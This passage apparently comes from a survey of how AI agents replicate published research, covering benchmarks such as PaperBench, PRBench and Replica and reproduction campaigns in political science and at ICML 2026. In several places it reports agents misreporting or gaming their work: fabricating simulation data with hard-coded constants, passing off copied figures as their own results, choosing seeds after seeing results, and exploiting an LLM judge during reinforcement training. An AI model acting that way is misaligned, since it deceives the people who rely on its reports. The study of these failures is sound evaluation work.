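Another agent then traced the errors in the poorly reproduced tables by comparing the authors' code with the reimplementation to find where they diverged. The most common cause was that the paper described the code incompletely or wrongly. The second was mistakes by the reimplementing agents, which were much rarer among the strongest agents. Other errors arose because data were missing or because the system's first step had omitted something from the methods description.

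A language model made these attributions, and the categories overlap. When authors don't explain which value means "Democrat", the omission counts as an error only if the agent guesses wrong. Stronger agents had fewer errors of this kind on the same papers because they guessed better. The count therefore depends on the agent as well as the papers, and better models may keep reducing it even if authors don't improve their documentation. Kohler and colleagues conclude that documentation may now limit replication more than the models do, which fits their strongest agents better than their weakest.

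#### Why the two studies differ so much

Much of the difference between over 85% in one study and at most 15% in the other comes from what each study counted. Kohler and colleagues counted individual coefficients, and a paper has 107 on average, so an agent could earn credit for the easy parts of a difficult paper. RECLAIM scores each paper as a single pass or fail.

The tolerances also differ widely. An estimate can have the correct sign, or fall inside the published confidence interval, and still be far from the published value. If a published coefficient is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, any estimate between 0.02 and 0.18 lies inside the interval, while RECLAIM's 5% rule would accept only 0.095 to 0.105. The social science study's success rate drops from over 85% to a little over 20% under its strict measure, which requires an average error of 2% or less over a whole table. That is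 much closer to RECLAIM's 15%.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Running a regression on data that someone has already collected is usually quick, so an agent can easily try again. Rebuilding a machine learning method often means training a network for hours, with results that vary from run to run. People had also already reproduced the 48 social science papers with the original code, while nobody had done this for RECLAIM's papers. Kohler and colleagues also used stronger models, in scaffolds that companies or open-source developers had refined.

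The RECLAIM agents should have had one advantage, because they knew the target value and could use it to detect their mistakes. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

### Physics simulations

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the same agents on physics simulations, which gives some idea of how much the task matters. It has 30 tasks from 11 areas of physics, including nuclear physics and quantum optics. In each task, the agent gets the full paper but no code and must reproduce the numerical results of a published simulation. Physicists at Peking University chose papers with detailed methods and reproduced each one themselves, so they knew the tasks were possible.

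As of March 2026, the best agent was GPT-5.3-Codex in Codex, with an average score of 34%. It scored 78% for understanding the method, 92% for delivering what the task asked for, 43% for correct code and 21% for accurate data. The overall score weights these parts at 5%, 5%, 30% and 60%, so a quarter of the 34 points came from understanding the method and delivering what the task asked for. No agent completed any task, which required more than 90% on all four parts.

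The same model and scaffold were among the better agents in the social science study, so weak models can't fully explain the low scores on reimplementation. The scoring also differs, but the errors that Qiu and colleagues describe would seldom arise when an agent reproduces a regression table.

Many of them came from code that ran without raising an error. In a task on shaping laser pulses, the agent left out one reordering step before a Fourier transform, which moved the pulse 500 femtoseconds from its correct position and left the relevant part of the output almost entirely zero. In a nuclear physics task, the agent replaced a set of linked equations with a simpler model that treats each particle separately. The total binding energies were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, where the tolerance was 0.5.

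Agents also filled gaps in a paper with the most common modern choice, even when it didn't fit. One older paper on the strong nuclear force used k for the tension of the "string" that binds quarks. The agent had adopted a newer formulation, in which the Greek letter kappa controls the quark mass, and misread k as kappa. A physicist would probably have noticed that the resulting quantities made no sense. Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never worked backwards from a strange output to its cause, or tested their code on a simple case with a known answer.

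Some agents made up data. In a simulation of a chain of quantum particles, the agent wrote most of the required algorithm but drew the figures from decay curves with hard-coded constants, which the instructions forbade. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during long jobs, a weakness that a longer memory or outside checks might reduce.

### Making the agent prove each claim

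In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (July 2026), Hans and Bilionis tried the second of these remedies. They had found that an agent told simply to replicate a paper often stopped partway through, or counted a figure copied from the paper's files as its own result. In their workflow, the agent first lists every computational claim it intends to reproduce. It then works on one claim at a time and saves its progress in files so that it can resume after an interruption.

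For each claim j, the agent has to assemble a bundle of evidence:

E_j = (ŷ_j, R_j, P_j, C_j, G_j)

Here ŷ_j is the new result, R_j is the record of the run that produced it, and P_j links the result to the code, the settings and the relevant passages of the paper. C_j is the comparison with the published claim, and G_j records where the result appears in the final report. Programs outside the agent check that the bundle is complete and compare digital fingerprints of the files to catch figures copied from the paper. The agent can't finish until every claim has passed. If the paper omits a detail, the agent has to write down its guess as a hypothesis and test it.

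Hans and Bilionis ran the workflow twelve times on four papers about using machine learning to solve or discover physical equations. All twelve runs finished, and the agents matched all 158 claims on their lists.

This perfect score isn't comparable with RECLAIM's 15%, because the agent decided which claims to list and what would count as a match. In repeated runs on the same paper, the agent divided it into different claims, applied different kinds of acceptance rule and varied in how close it came to the published numbers. Three of the papers date from 2016 and 2017 and are very well known, so the models' training data may have included other people's implementations. Bilionis is a co-author of the fourth.

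The workflow addresses early stopping by requiring the agent to continue until the files are complete. It also leaves a record that a person can inspect. But the number of matches could measure success only if someone other than the agent set the claims and tolerances, as Salunkhe and colleagues did.

### One published distance, twelve analyses

Even a fixed target and a close match leave open whether the agent did what the authors did. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, examined this with a 2022 astronomy paper by Rix and colleagues on an old population of stars near the centre of the Milky Way. These stars contain few elements heavier than helium. Rix and colleagues reported that their distances from the centre have a spread of about 2.7 kiloparsecs. (A kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years.)

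Agents that tried to reproduce the paper always recovered the main finding, that such stars are concentrated towards the centre, but they repeatedly got the numbers wrong. When they applied the selection rule in the text, they got almost 30,000 stars, while the paper's sample had between 18,000 and 20,000. The spread was also wrong.

Wang and colleagues then identified three choices that the paper did not settle. There were three plausible ways to select the stars. The analysis could cover the whole sky or leave out the crowded band along the plane of the galaxy. It could also include or omit a correction to the parallaxes, the tiny shifts in a star's apparent position that astronomers use to calculate its distance. These options gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications, and the agents ran all of them without using the published value to choose among them.

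The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, so the largest was 63% above the smallest. Only one specification, which combined a particular selection of stars with the whole sky and the parallax correction, gave about 2.70.

The correction is only 0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond, but it has a large effect on distant stars. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a star with a measured parallax of 0.125 appears to be 8 kiloparsecs away, roughly as far as the centre of the galaxy. Adding 0.02 to the parallax reduces that distance to 6.9 kiloparsecs.

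Rix and colleagues had given this correction in their paper. The agents had read the correction and could repeat its value, but they did not connect it with the later calculation until the twelve results showed how much it mattered. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection at once. The twelve specifications were also not equally defensible, because half of them omitted a correction that the paper discussed. The full range therefore overstates how much the paper leaves open.

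Wang and colleagues also looked for gaps in 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and found that 11 did not fully specify how to get from the data to the published number. In one paper, the number of simulated universes is 330 in the text, 1,000 in one part of a figure and 200 in another. A paper counted among the 11 if it left even one choice unresolved, whether or not that choice changed the result. Some of the apparent gaps were points on which two language models had read the same paper differently. A human expert reviewed the list, but 11 of 13 is better read as a sign that such gaps are common than as a rate of irreproducible papers. The September 2026 version of the study doesn't name the models, so the agents' failures can't be tied to a particular generation of models.

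The match at 2.70 shows that an analysis fitting the paper's description can produce the published number from the public data, so a simple mistake, such as a misprint in the result, is unlikely. It does not show that the agents used the same stars as Rix and colleagues, because the agents had been unable to recover the paper's sample size and two wrong choices can cancel each other out.

A match is especially weak evidence when it follows many attempts. Twelve results spread evenly between 2.16 and 3.53 kiloparsecs would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so any published value in that range would lie within about 3% of one of them and pass RECLAIM's 5% test. An agent that knows the published value can therefore "reproduce" almost any value in the range by changing its analysis until the numbers agree. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by fixing all twelve specifications in advance and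 reporting every result, although they had chosen the three disputed steps after seeing earlier attempts fail.

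## Grading a replication, and training agents on the grade

Most attempts to replicate a whole paper end between success and failure. An agent may implement the right method but run out of time before it produces the main table. Under pass-or-fail grading, that attempt scores the same as one that produced nothing, so some benchmarks divide the work into small requirements and give credit for each one the agent meets. These scores can show progress long before any agent can replicate a whole paper. Developers can also train models on these scores, which makes flaws in the grading matter more, because a model learns whatever raises its score.

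### A tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed scheme of this kind, built at OpenAI. It uses 20 papers that earned a Spotlight or Oral presentation at a leading machine learning conference in 2024. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, but may not use their code. It has to submit its own code with a single script that regenerates the results. The graders run this script on a fresh machine, which helps them tell computed results from numbers the agent wrote into a file.

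Two engineers drafted a grading rubric for each paper and revised it with one of the paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. Each rubric is a tree. The top node is replicating the whole paper, the nodes below it are the main contributions, and so on down to requirements that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. These last requirements are called leaves, and the 20 trees have 8,316 of them in total. A code development leaf is met if the source code appears to implement something correctly, an execution leaf if the script ran it, and a result match leaf if the output agrees with the paper's finding.

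Each leaf scores 1 or 0. The score S of any node above the leaves is the weighted average of the nodes directly below it:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score of a lower node and w is its weight, which reflects the node's importance to the paper rather than its difficulty. Repeating this calculation up the tree gives the score for the paper.

The following invented rubric shows the arithmetic. It covers a paper that compares a new method with a baseline, then removes one component of the method to see how much it contributed (an ablation).

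| Branch | Requirement | Type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison (weight 3) | Correct code for the new method | code | 2 | 1 |
| | Correct code for the baseline | code | 1 | 1 |
| | Completed training of both | execution | 1 | 0 |
| | Advantage similar to the paper's | result | 1 | 0 |
| Ablation (weight 1) | Correct code without the component | code | 2 | 0 |
| | Completed training | execution | 1 | 0 |
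| | Drop in accuracy similar to the paper's | result | 1 | 0 |

The main comparison scores (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6 and the ablation scores 0, so the agent scores (3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.45 on the paper without training anything. That is 45 of the 57.5 percentage points available for code and none of the other 42.5.

Starace and colleagues included code and execution leaves so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Only 566 of their 8,316 leaves, or 7%, concern results. The leaves have different weights, so 7% is not the share of points given for results, but a mid-range score can still be weak evidence that the agent reproduced any finding.

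Other weightings would give other scores. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), for example, weights 150 reproduction tasks 1, 2 or 3 for easy, medium or hard, and gives half credit for partly met requirements. If the easy, medium and hard groups had equal total points before weighting, an agent that completed all the easy tasks and nothing else would score 17% with these weights and 33% without them.

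### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In PaperBench's main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, averaging 21.0%, while OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. With a second scaffold that prevented agents from stopping early, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. The real scores were as lopsided as those in the invented example. In the main test, Claude earned 35.4% of the points for code, 1.8% for execution and 0.7% for results.

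For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a doctorate in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%. The agent was ahead at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The humans had the advantage of being scored on the best of three attempts, and they could use AI assistants. Even so, they earned only 8.9% of the points for results, compared with 72.4% for code, so the agents' low scores for results are not due only to the agents' weaknesses.

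These figures are now out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limit measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. Newer scores are available for PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the code leaves and never runs the code. On this variant, o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. *ReproAgent* (2026) reports 73.7% for a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 73.5% for a rival system, DeepCode, using the same model.

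The same paper compares its 73.7% with 19.8% for the simple agent of 2025, but the 19.8% is an average of full PaperBench scores, which also count execution and results. The 54-point gain is therefore a difference between scores on two different measures. A high Code-Dev score also does not guarantee a high full score. For o1, the correlation between the two was only 0.48.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, does run the code. It has 93 tasks in fields such as antenna design, photonics, chemistry and robotics, where the agent has to operate specialised simulation software. It also grades with a weighted sum of requirements, and counts a paper as fully reproduced if it scores above 90%. In October 2026 the best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, averaged 59% but fully reproduced only 13 of the 93 papers (14%). Qiu and colleagues had found the same kind of gap between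 average scores and full reproductions in physics.

The PaperBench agents mostly failed to get their code to run at all, but since 2025 the weak point seems to have moved to validation, which means showing that the output supports the paper's claim. GPT-6 Astra earned 73% of the points for setting up the scientific model, 69% for running it and 53% for validation. Validation was also the weakest stage for all ten agents that Wu and colleagues tested, though the comparison with PaperBench is rough because the papers and rubrics differ. In one task, on a device that couples light into an optical chip, GPT-6 Astra's simulation ran and got full marks for execution, but it got 42% for validation because its output did not adequately support the published result.

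### Language models as graders

Grading one PaperBench attempt by hand can take an expert tens of hours. Starace and colleagues therefore had a language model, o3-mini, grade each leaf separately, using the paper, the rubric and the relevant files, for about $66 per attempt. This judge reached an F1 score of 0.83 when tested against human grades for attempts at five papers.

The judge was most accurate on result leaves (0.94) and least accurate on code leaves (0.72), where the agents earned most of their points. Comparing a number with a published one is easier than deciding from the source code alone whether a program implements a method correctly. RECLAIM's auditor addresses part of this problem by tracing every reported number to the run that produced it (Salunkhe et al.).

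Human experts can also grade the process separately from the outcome. For *ReplicationBench* (2025), ten researchers read the logs of agents that had tried to replicate their astrophysics papers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 4.3 out of 5 for understanding the intent of the task and 3.4 for carrying it out. Researchers with several papers in the benchmark rated the one on which agents had scored best, so these ratings probably overstate Claude's typical performance.

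### Replica: turning figures into training tasks

Once a program can grade replications, developers can use the grade as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model makes many attempts and training makes the behaviour in the higher-graded ones more likely. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (August 2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the company Inherent used this method to train an agent called Faraday on a set of tasks called Replica.

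Replica has 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. For each task, Gemini 2.5 Pro located a results figure, software removed it from the paper, and the researchers checked the task by hand. The agent receives the rest of the paper and the figure's caption. It has one hour and a seventh of a GPU to write the experiment, run it and draw the missing figure. Many original experiments would not fit within those limits, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim. The 242 training tasks come from machine learning papers, and the 68 test tasks come from papers that apply machine learning to science, such as weather forecasting and materials discovery.

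Writing PaperBench's rubrics took weeks of human work per paper. Claude Opus 4.7 writes Replica's rubrics, without access to the missing figure, to keep them focused on the paper's claim rather than details such as the range of an axis. The judge gives a score from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria and averages the scores: visual similarity to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, fidelity to the method, experimental effort and integrity.

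One rubric covers a 2002 paper that tests whether extra "peephole" connections help an LSTM, a type of neural network with a memory, learn precise timing. For fidelity to the method, an agent gets 0 if it trains only one version of the network, 0.5 if it builds versions with and without peepholes but leaves out some of the extra connections, and 1 if it builds both correctly and compares them at several time intervals.

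The judge is GPT-5.5 running in Codex. It sees the original figure, the agent's code and the full log. It has ten minutes to investigate and can rerun parts of the code. The agent never sees the rubric.

### How the grade changes the model

Faraday is a version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. It writes no code itself and is instructed to plan the experiments, delegate all programming to OpenAI's Codex and assess what Codex returns. Training changes only the Qwen model.

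The training method is a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which compares several attempts at the same task. Each training step uses eight attempts at each of ten tasks and proceeds as follows.

1. The judge grades each attempt three times, and the average becomes the attempt's reward, r. Averaging reduces the effect of a single erratic grade.
2. The program calculates each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven attempts at the task:

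   Aᵢ = rᵢ − (sum of the other seven rewards) / 7

An attempt that scores 0.70 when the others average 0.56 has an advantage of +0.14. Subtracting the average adjusts for difficulty, since 0.70 may be excellent on a hard figure and poor on an easy one.
3. The judge also estimates how much each turn (one message or action by the agent) contributed to the outcome, and the program multiplies the advantage by this weight. In the example, a turn with weight 2 would count as +0.28, and one with weight 0.5 as +0.07. The weights average 1 over the text of an attempt, so they redistribute credit without adding any.
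4. The update makes the text in turns with a positive advantage more likely and in turns with a negative advantage less likely. Limits on the size of each change, and a small penalty for drifting from the original model, keep one batch of grades from changing the model too much.

Turn weights are useful because an hour-long attempt may depend on a few decisions. Without them, a careless step in a good attempt gets as much credit as the choice that made it succeed. When Falck and colleagues removed the weights late in training, performance collapsed after about 50 steps. But they had added the weights and the threefold grading only for roughly the last quarter of the 659 training steps. The earlier steps used a single grade and gave every turn equal credit.

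### Faraday, Claude and GPT-5.5

Falck and colleagues compared Faraday with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, with eight attempts per task. Faraday had a higher average score than both on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. The test tasks are the fairer comparison because Faraday was trained on the others. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's.

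GPT-5.5 also did Faraday's programming, so the result shows that a small trained supervisor can improve a much larger model's output, not that a 27-billion-parameter model by itself can replicate papers better than the larger one. The training was essential, because the original Qwen model in the same role did worse than all the other agents.

The same judge supplied both the training reward and the score, so Faraday may have partly learned that judge's preferences. To test whether instructions alone could close the gap between GPT-5.5 and Faraday, Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the logs and the judge's comments. The rewrites barely helped, which makes it less likely that Faraday's lead comes from a few simple tricks that a prompt could describe, but training can also instil subtler habits.

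Human rankings offer a more independent check, and they support the judge only weakly. In the first of two studies, researchers who had or were studying for doctorates ranked attempts at ten tasks. The study measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed ones. The judge's agreement with humans was 0.19, which means they put about 60% of pairs in the same order. Agreement between two humans was 0.30. Two runs of the judge agreed much more closely, at 0.66. The study used tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so agreement with humans may be higher on ordinary tasks.

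In the second study, experts compared attempts from all three agents and ranked Faraday's first in 29 of 41 cases, well above the one-third expected by chance. But the study included only cases in which the judge had already given Faraday a clear lead. It shows that experts often agree with the judge when the difference in score is large, but not whether they would prefer Faraday on average.

### Whether replication teaches research

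Falck and colleagues claim that replication trains skills that open-ended research also needs. They argue that a replicator has to decide what to test, how to fit the experiment into a budget and whether a result makes sense. Someone designing a new experiment makes the same kinds of decisions with less guidance. Many human researchers also begin by replicating existing work.

Some of the evidence supports this. Faraday's advantage carried over to scientific fields absent from its training, and an early version improved when paired with a stronger coding agent than the one it had trained with. Faraday beat Claude on five of eight tasks with budgets of up to eight hours and eight GPUs, although each agent had only one attempt per task.

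Faraday also showed better experimental judgement in individual runs. For example, one figure in a paper on Voyager, an agent that learns skills in the game Minecraft, shows whether those skills help with new tasks. Faraday ran a learning phase first, while the best Claude attempt supplied a ready-made library that included skills for solving the test tasks, so nothing had to be learned. Falck and colleagues chose such examples from the cases where Faraday's lead was largest, so the examples don't show how common this difference is.

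The most direct test of the claim used 20 altered tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote two variants of each of ten figures, one with a different dataset and one with a different claim. Faraday outscored GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 tasks. Falck and colleagues call this innovation "in a weak sense" and caution that nobody had validated the judge on such tasks.

Scores on the variants with changed claims are especially hard to interpret, because most of these variants reverse the published finding. The original paper on Adam, a standard training algorithm, shows that leaving out one correction step can make training unstable, while the variant says the step is unnecessary. If the original finding is right, a sound experiment should contradict the variant. The rubrics can reward an agent for reporting this conflict honestly, but they also reward figures that support the stated claim, so a high score could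 reflect either good science or an experiment adjusted to produce the expected result. The agent also still received the question and the expected answer in all 20 tasks. None tested whether it could find a question worth asking or recognise that someone had already answered it, and training on a replication reward gives it no practice at either.

#### Satisfying the judge without sound work

An agent can also raise its grade in ways that make the research worse. The prompt that Claude rewrote for GPT-5.5 warns against several found in earlier attempts: choosing random seeds after seeing the results, cropping a graph to its most favourable part, giving the model the correct answers, and labelling a small model with the size of the one in the paper. The judge noticed most of these faults, but training would reinforce any that it missed.

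Other benchmarks have had similar problems. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs for using banned websites, and say they cannot rule out loopholes in their rubrics. In *PaperBenchX*, some submissions relied on saved results, so the graders could not regenerate the evidence. Graders can detect this reliance by rerunning the code, but rerunning it does not reveal that a simulation models the wrong physical system if the resulting curve happens to be plausible.

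Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards may leave fewer opportunities for such gaming than a fixed automatic test, though they consider the question unsettled. Unlike a numerical test, their judge can inspect how the agent reached its result. But the judge is also a language model with consistent biases, and hundreds of training steps against it give a model many chances to find them.

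Replica's choice of famous, highly cited papers creates a further bias. Their claims are usually right, so an agent rarely gains by doubting them. In a broader sample, some claims would be false, and a reward for reproducing them could teach an agent to keep adjusting an experiment until the expected effect appeared. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that expanding Replica would require judges that can recognise when a result doesn't replicate, and agents that test for this thoroughly and report it.

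## Replicating whole literatures, and what a failed replication means

Now that an agent can rerun many papers for a few dollars each, researchers can use one to check hundreds of papers that nobody has checked before. Several of the benchmarks use results that a person has already reproduced, so a failure counts against the agent. When an unchecked paper fails to replicate, the fault may lie with the agent or with the paper, and someone has to find out which before accusing the paper's authors. Three campaigns in 2026 ran into this problem, one in political science and two in machine learning.

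### Rerunning 384 political science studies

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) sampled 384 of the 3,464 quantitative papers that three leading political science journals published between 2010 and 2025, taking eight per journal per year. They tried to rerun each paper from its authors' code and data.

A language model that improvises while repairing a script could change the result, or give different answers on different days. Xu and Yang therefore had fixed programs do all the calculations, so a given version of the workflow always produces the same numbers from the same files. Their model, Claude, reads error messages, chooses among predefined repairs and decides which step comes next. Written instructions connect Claude to the programs and record solutions to earlier problems. When a fault kept recurring, Xu and Yang added a general repair for it to the next version.

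The workflow handles a paper as follows.

1. It finds the link to the replication package in the PDF, downloads the files, repairs paths and missing software, runs all the code and records every regression coefficient that comes out.
2. It extracts the coefficients printed in the paper's main regression tables. It rounds each computed coefficient to the same number of decimal places as the printed one and looks for an exact match. Each computed value can match only one printed value.
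3. If 80% or fewer of the printed coefficients have a match, it tries up to three rounds of repairs before giving a verdict. Only a paper with every coefficient matched counts as fully reproducible.

For papers where the workflow got as far as running code, the median time was under ten minutes. One of them, Rueda's 2017 study of vote buying in Colombia, came with 25 scripts. The workflow matched 31 of its 35 coefficients. The other four depended on a survey file that Rueda's package leaves out because access to the survey is restricted.

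| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| No public replication package | 109 |
| Restricted or inaccessible data | 24 |
| Code ran, but some coefficients did not match | 14 |
| Fully reproducible | 237 |

Missing materials explain 133 of the 147 failures. Among the 251 papers with usable data and code, 94.4% were fully reproducible. Some of the missing data may be public, because the workflow does not fetch datasets, such as government surveys, that authors left on other websites.

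Xu and Yang also describe 15 unresolved papers one by one, and hardly any of these failures is evidence that a published number is wrong. They trace ten to the papers' own materials, usually a missing or unreadable data file. They attribute only one of those ten to a mismatch between the printed coefficients and those the released code produces. In four more papers, the workflow itself failed, for instance because the printed table showed transformed coefficients that it could not reconstruct. For the last paper, they could not tell whether the available code belonged to the main table or to an appendix.

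Reproducibility improved greatly after the journals changed their rules. In 2014, 27 political science journals, including these three, committed to requiring public data. The share of papers that are fully reproducible, weighted to represent all 3,464, rose from 29.6% before the journals implemented the policy to 79.8% afterwards. The *American Journal of Political Science*, which hired an outside institute in 2015 to run authors' code before publication, has the highest rate since the change, at 84.4%. The timing suggests the rules mattered, although three journals are too few to rule out other explanations.

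Two features of the method may make the rates slightly too high. The workflow matches coefficients by value, so a printed 0.02 can match any unrelated coefficient between 0.015 and 0.025. People also reviewed the failures, so they were more likely to catch a false failure than a false success. However, a separate test was reassuring. It used 67 studies whose main estimates an earlier project had verified by hand, all based on instrumental variables, a method for estimating causal effects. The workflow could download only 55 of the packages because the other 12 were no longer online, but it reproduced all 67 studies when Xu and Yang supplied saved copies.

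In a larger economics study, *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran a language model on 4,452 replication packages from five journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. Much of the apparent conflict with Xu and Yang's result probably comes from what each team counted. Xu and Yang looked only at coefficients in the main regression tables, while the economics count includes appendices. A flagged discrepancy is also only a difference to investigate, and many may be harmless.

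### The ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge

From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine learning models and data, invited anyone with a coding agent to test the claims of papers accepted at ICML, a major machine learning conference. Participants published a logbook for each paper with their code, runs and results. An automated judge then gave a verdict on every claim, and the organisers checked only the prizewinners by hand, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro*.

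*What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (Abid) reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The organisers had extracted 35,908 claims from these papers.

| Result | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one claim verified | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Every claim reproduced | 266 | 12% |
| At least one claim falsified or contested | about 510 | 23% |
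| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 | 11% |

The categories overlap, since a paper can have one verified claim and another that failed. Participants also picked the papers themselves, so the sample is not random.

#### Small tests and the points system

Many claims ended without a clear verdict, often because files were missing or the test was too small. Hugging Face's published rules gave two points for a full reproduction or a full falsification, one for a "toy" test at reduced scale, and none for anything else. Participants were supposed to use a toy test only when the real experiment was not feasible, and to label it. Replacing a commercial language model with a similar open one still counted as a full test, unless the model was the paper's own contribution.

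Limited funding was one reason the tests were small. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the first 750 participants to apply could get $20 of GPU time, which pays for little neural network training. Some tests had little to do with the paper. In *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, JIghomena attempted to reproduce PipeSD, a system for splitting the work of running a language model between a remote server and a local device. The logbook contains Claude Haiku 4.5's results on ten maths problems, with two attempts each. The model solved seven, and the second attempt made no difference. This doesn't test whether PipeSD is efficient, but the logbook includes an estimate that it would earn four points for toy-scale results.

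Falsifications and confirmations earned the same points, so agents gained nothing by agreeing with a paper. But a careful "inconclusive" earned none, which encouraged firm verdicts on thin evidence. The points also rewarded volume. The two leading participants were credited with 363 and 352 logbooks, or about 19 papers a day each, so they can't have examined many of them closely themselves.

#### When two agents disagree

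These last figures come from a commenter who rebuilt the leaderboard in reply to a post by ProCreations, the runner-up. The commenter also found 405 claims, across 240 papers, that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and falsified in another. ProCreations had 267 falsifications, and for 142 of them the judge had marked the same claim as verified for another agent.

One of these claims was a mathematical corollary about a parameter α, which the paper says holds up to and including α = 2/3. ProCreations's agent tested α = 2/3 at 60 settings of a second parameter and found that the claim failed. Another participant's agent tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three settings. It also saw a failure near 0.66 but attributed it to slow convergence. The judge, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, accepted both logbooks because each one's evidence supported its own conclusion. As the commenter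 pointed out, a verdict applies to the logbook, not the paper. The verdicts therefore don't show that the agent that tested 2/3 ran the more informative experiment.

Some of the failures exposed errors in the papers. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the paper and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length. Authors confirmed several findings and began to correct their papers. People who reviewed other supposed falsifications found that they were wrong.

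### SAI's check of the top papers

ICML selected 168 of its 23,918 submissions in 2026, about 0.7%, for oral presentation. SAI, a group co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined all 168. Its system reads each paper, downloads any code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper's claims. According to an August article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), 104 of the papers had public code and SAI completed reproductions of 105. It reproduced more than 40% of a paper's claims in 34 of these cases and more than 80% in only eight.

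Huxiu summarizes this as more than nine in ten top papers failing verification, which is too strong. The median paper had 28% to 30% of its claims reproduced, but this counts as failures the experiments that SAI never ran, stopped early or could not fit on its hardware. Without those, the median rises to between 42% and 50%, which is still low for the conference's most highly rated papers. The remaining failures have several causes, including code that would not run, incomplete instructions and results that differed from the paper. Four papers relied on commercial models that their providers have since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly.

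SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each paper in full at Google Cloud's list prices. The median was about $8,900, but seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million. Rerunning a regression costs almost nothing by comparison. This helps explain why political scientists can check a literature in days, while many machine learning claims go untested even when the code is public.

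### What a mismatch can mean

When an agent's number differs from the published one, the paper may be wrong. One paper in SAI's sample says its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained, about eight times as many. This looks like an error in the paper's main selling point, but the authors may have uploaded a different version of the model from the one they describe, which only they can confirm.

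The paper may instead be vague, like the astronomy paper whose description allowed twelve different analyses. A mismatch then reveals a gap in the description, and the finding itself may still be sound.

Necessary files may also be missing. Another paper in SAI's sample has a table of reliability scores assigned by a language model, but the code includes neither that model nor a script that calculates the table. A checker can fairly report that nobody outside the team can verify those scores, but the scores could still be right.

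Finally, a replication may fail because the agent misread the method, used the wrong data or stopped too soon. Stopping too soon can also lead an agent to confirm a false claim. This happened in the ICML challenge, where some counterexamples appeared only after a long run.

A replication's result can be compared with the paper's only if the experiment ran. When the two differ, an investigator can often narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the original code produces the published number and the agent's code doesn't, either the paper's description of the method or the agent's work is at fault. If the original code produces a different number on the original data, the agent's programming is an unlikely cause, and the investigator can check for a difference in software versions or an error in the paper.

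### False alarms

Even an accurate checker produces mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 5% of published claims are wrong, and an agent flags 90% of the wrong claims and 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it would flag 45 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones. Of those 140 flags, 95 (68%) would be false alarms.

In general, if p is the share of claims that are wrong, d the share of wrong claims that the agent flags and f the share of right claims that it flags, then

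share of flags that are correct = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

| Claims that are wrong (p) | Wrong claims flagged (d) | Right claims flagged (f) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 99% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% | 79% |

Cutting false alarms helps much more here than finding more of the errors. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured what share of known errors language models detect in papers that evaluate policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, in February 2026, the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in tests with a single error. Even so, going from 90% to 99% in the invented example would raise the share of correct flags by only two percentage points.

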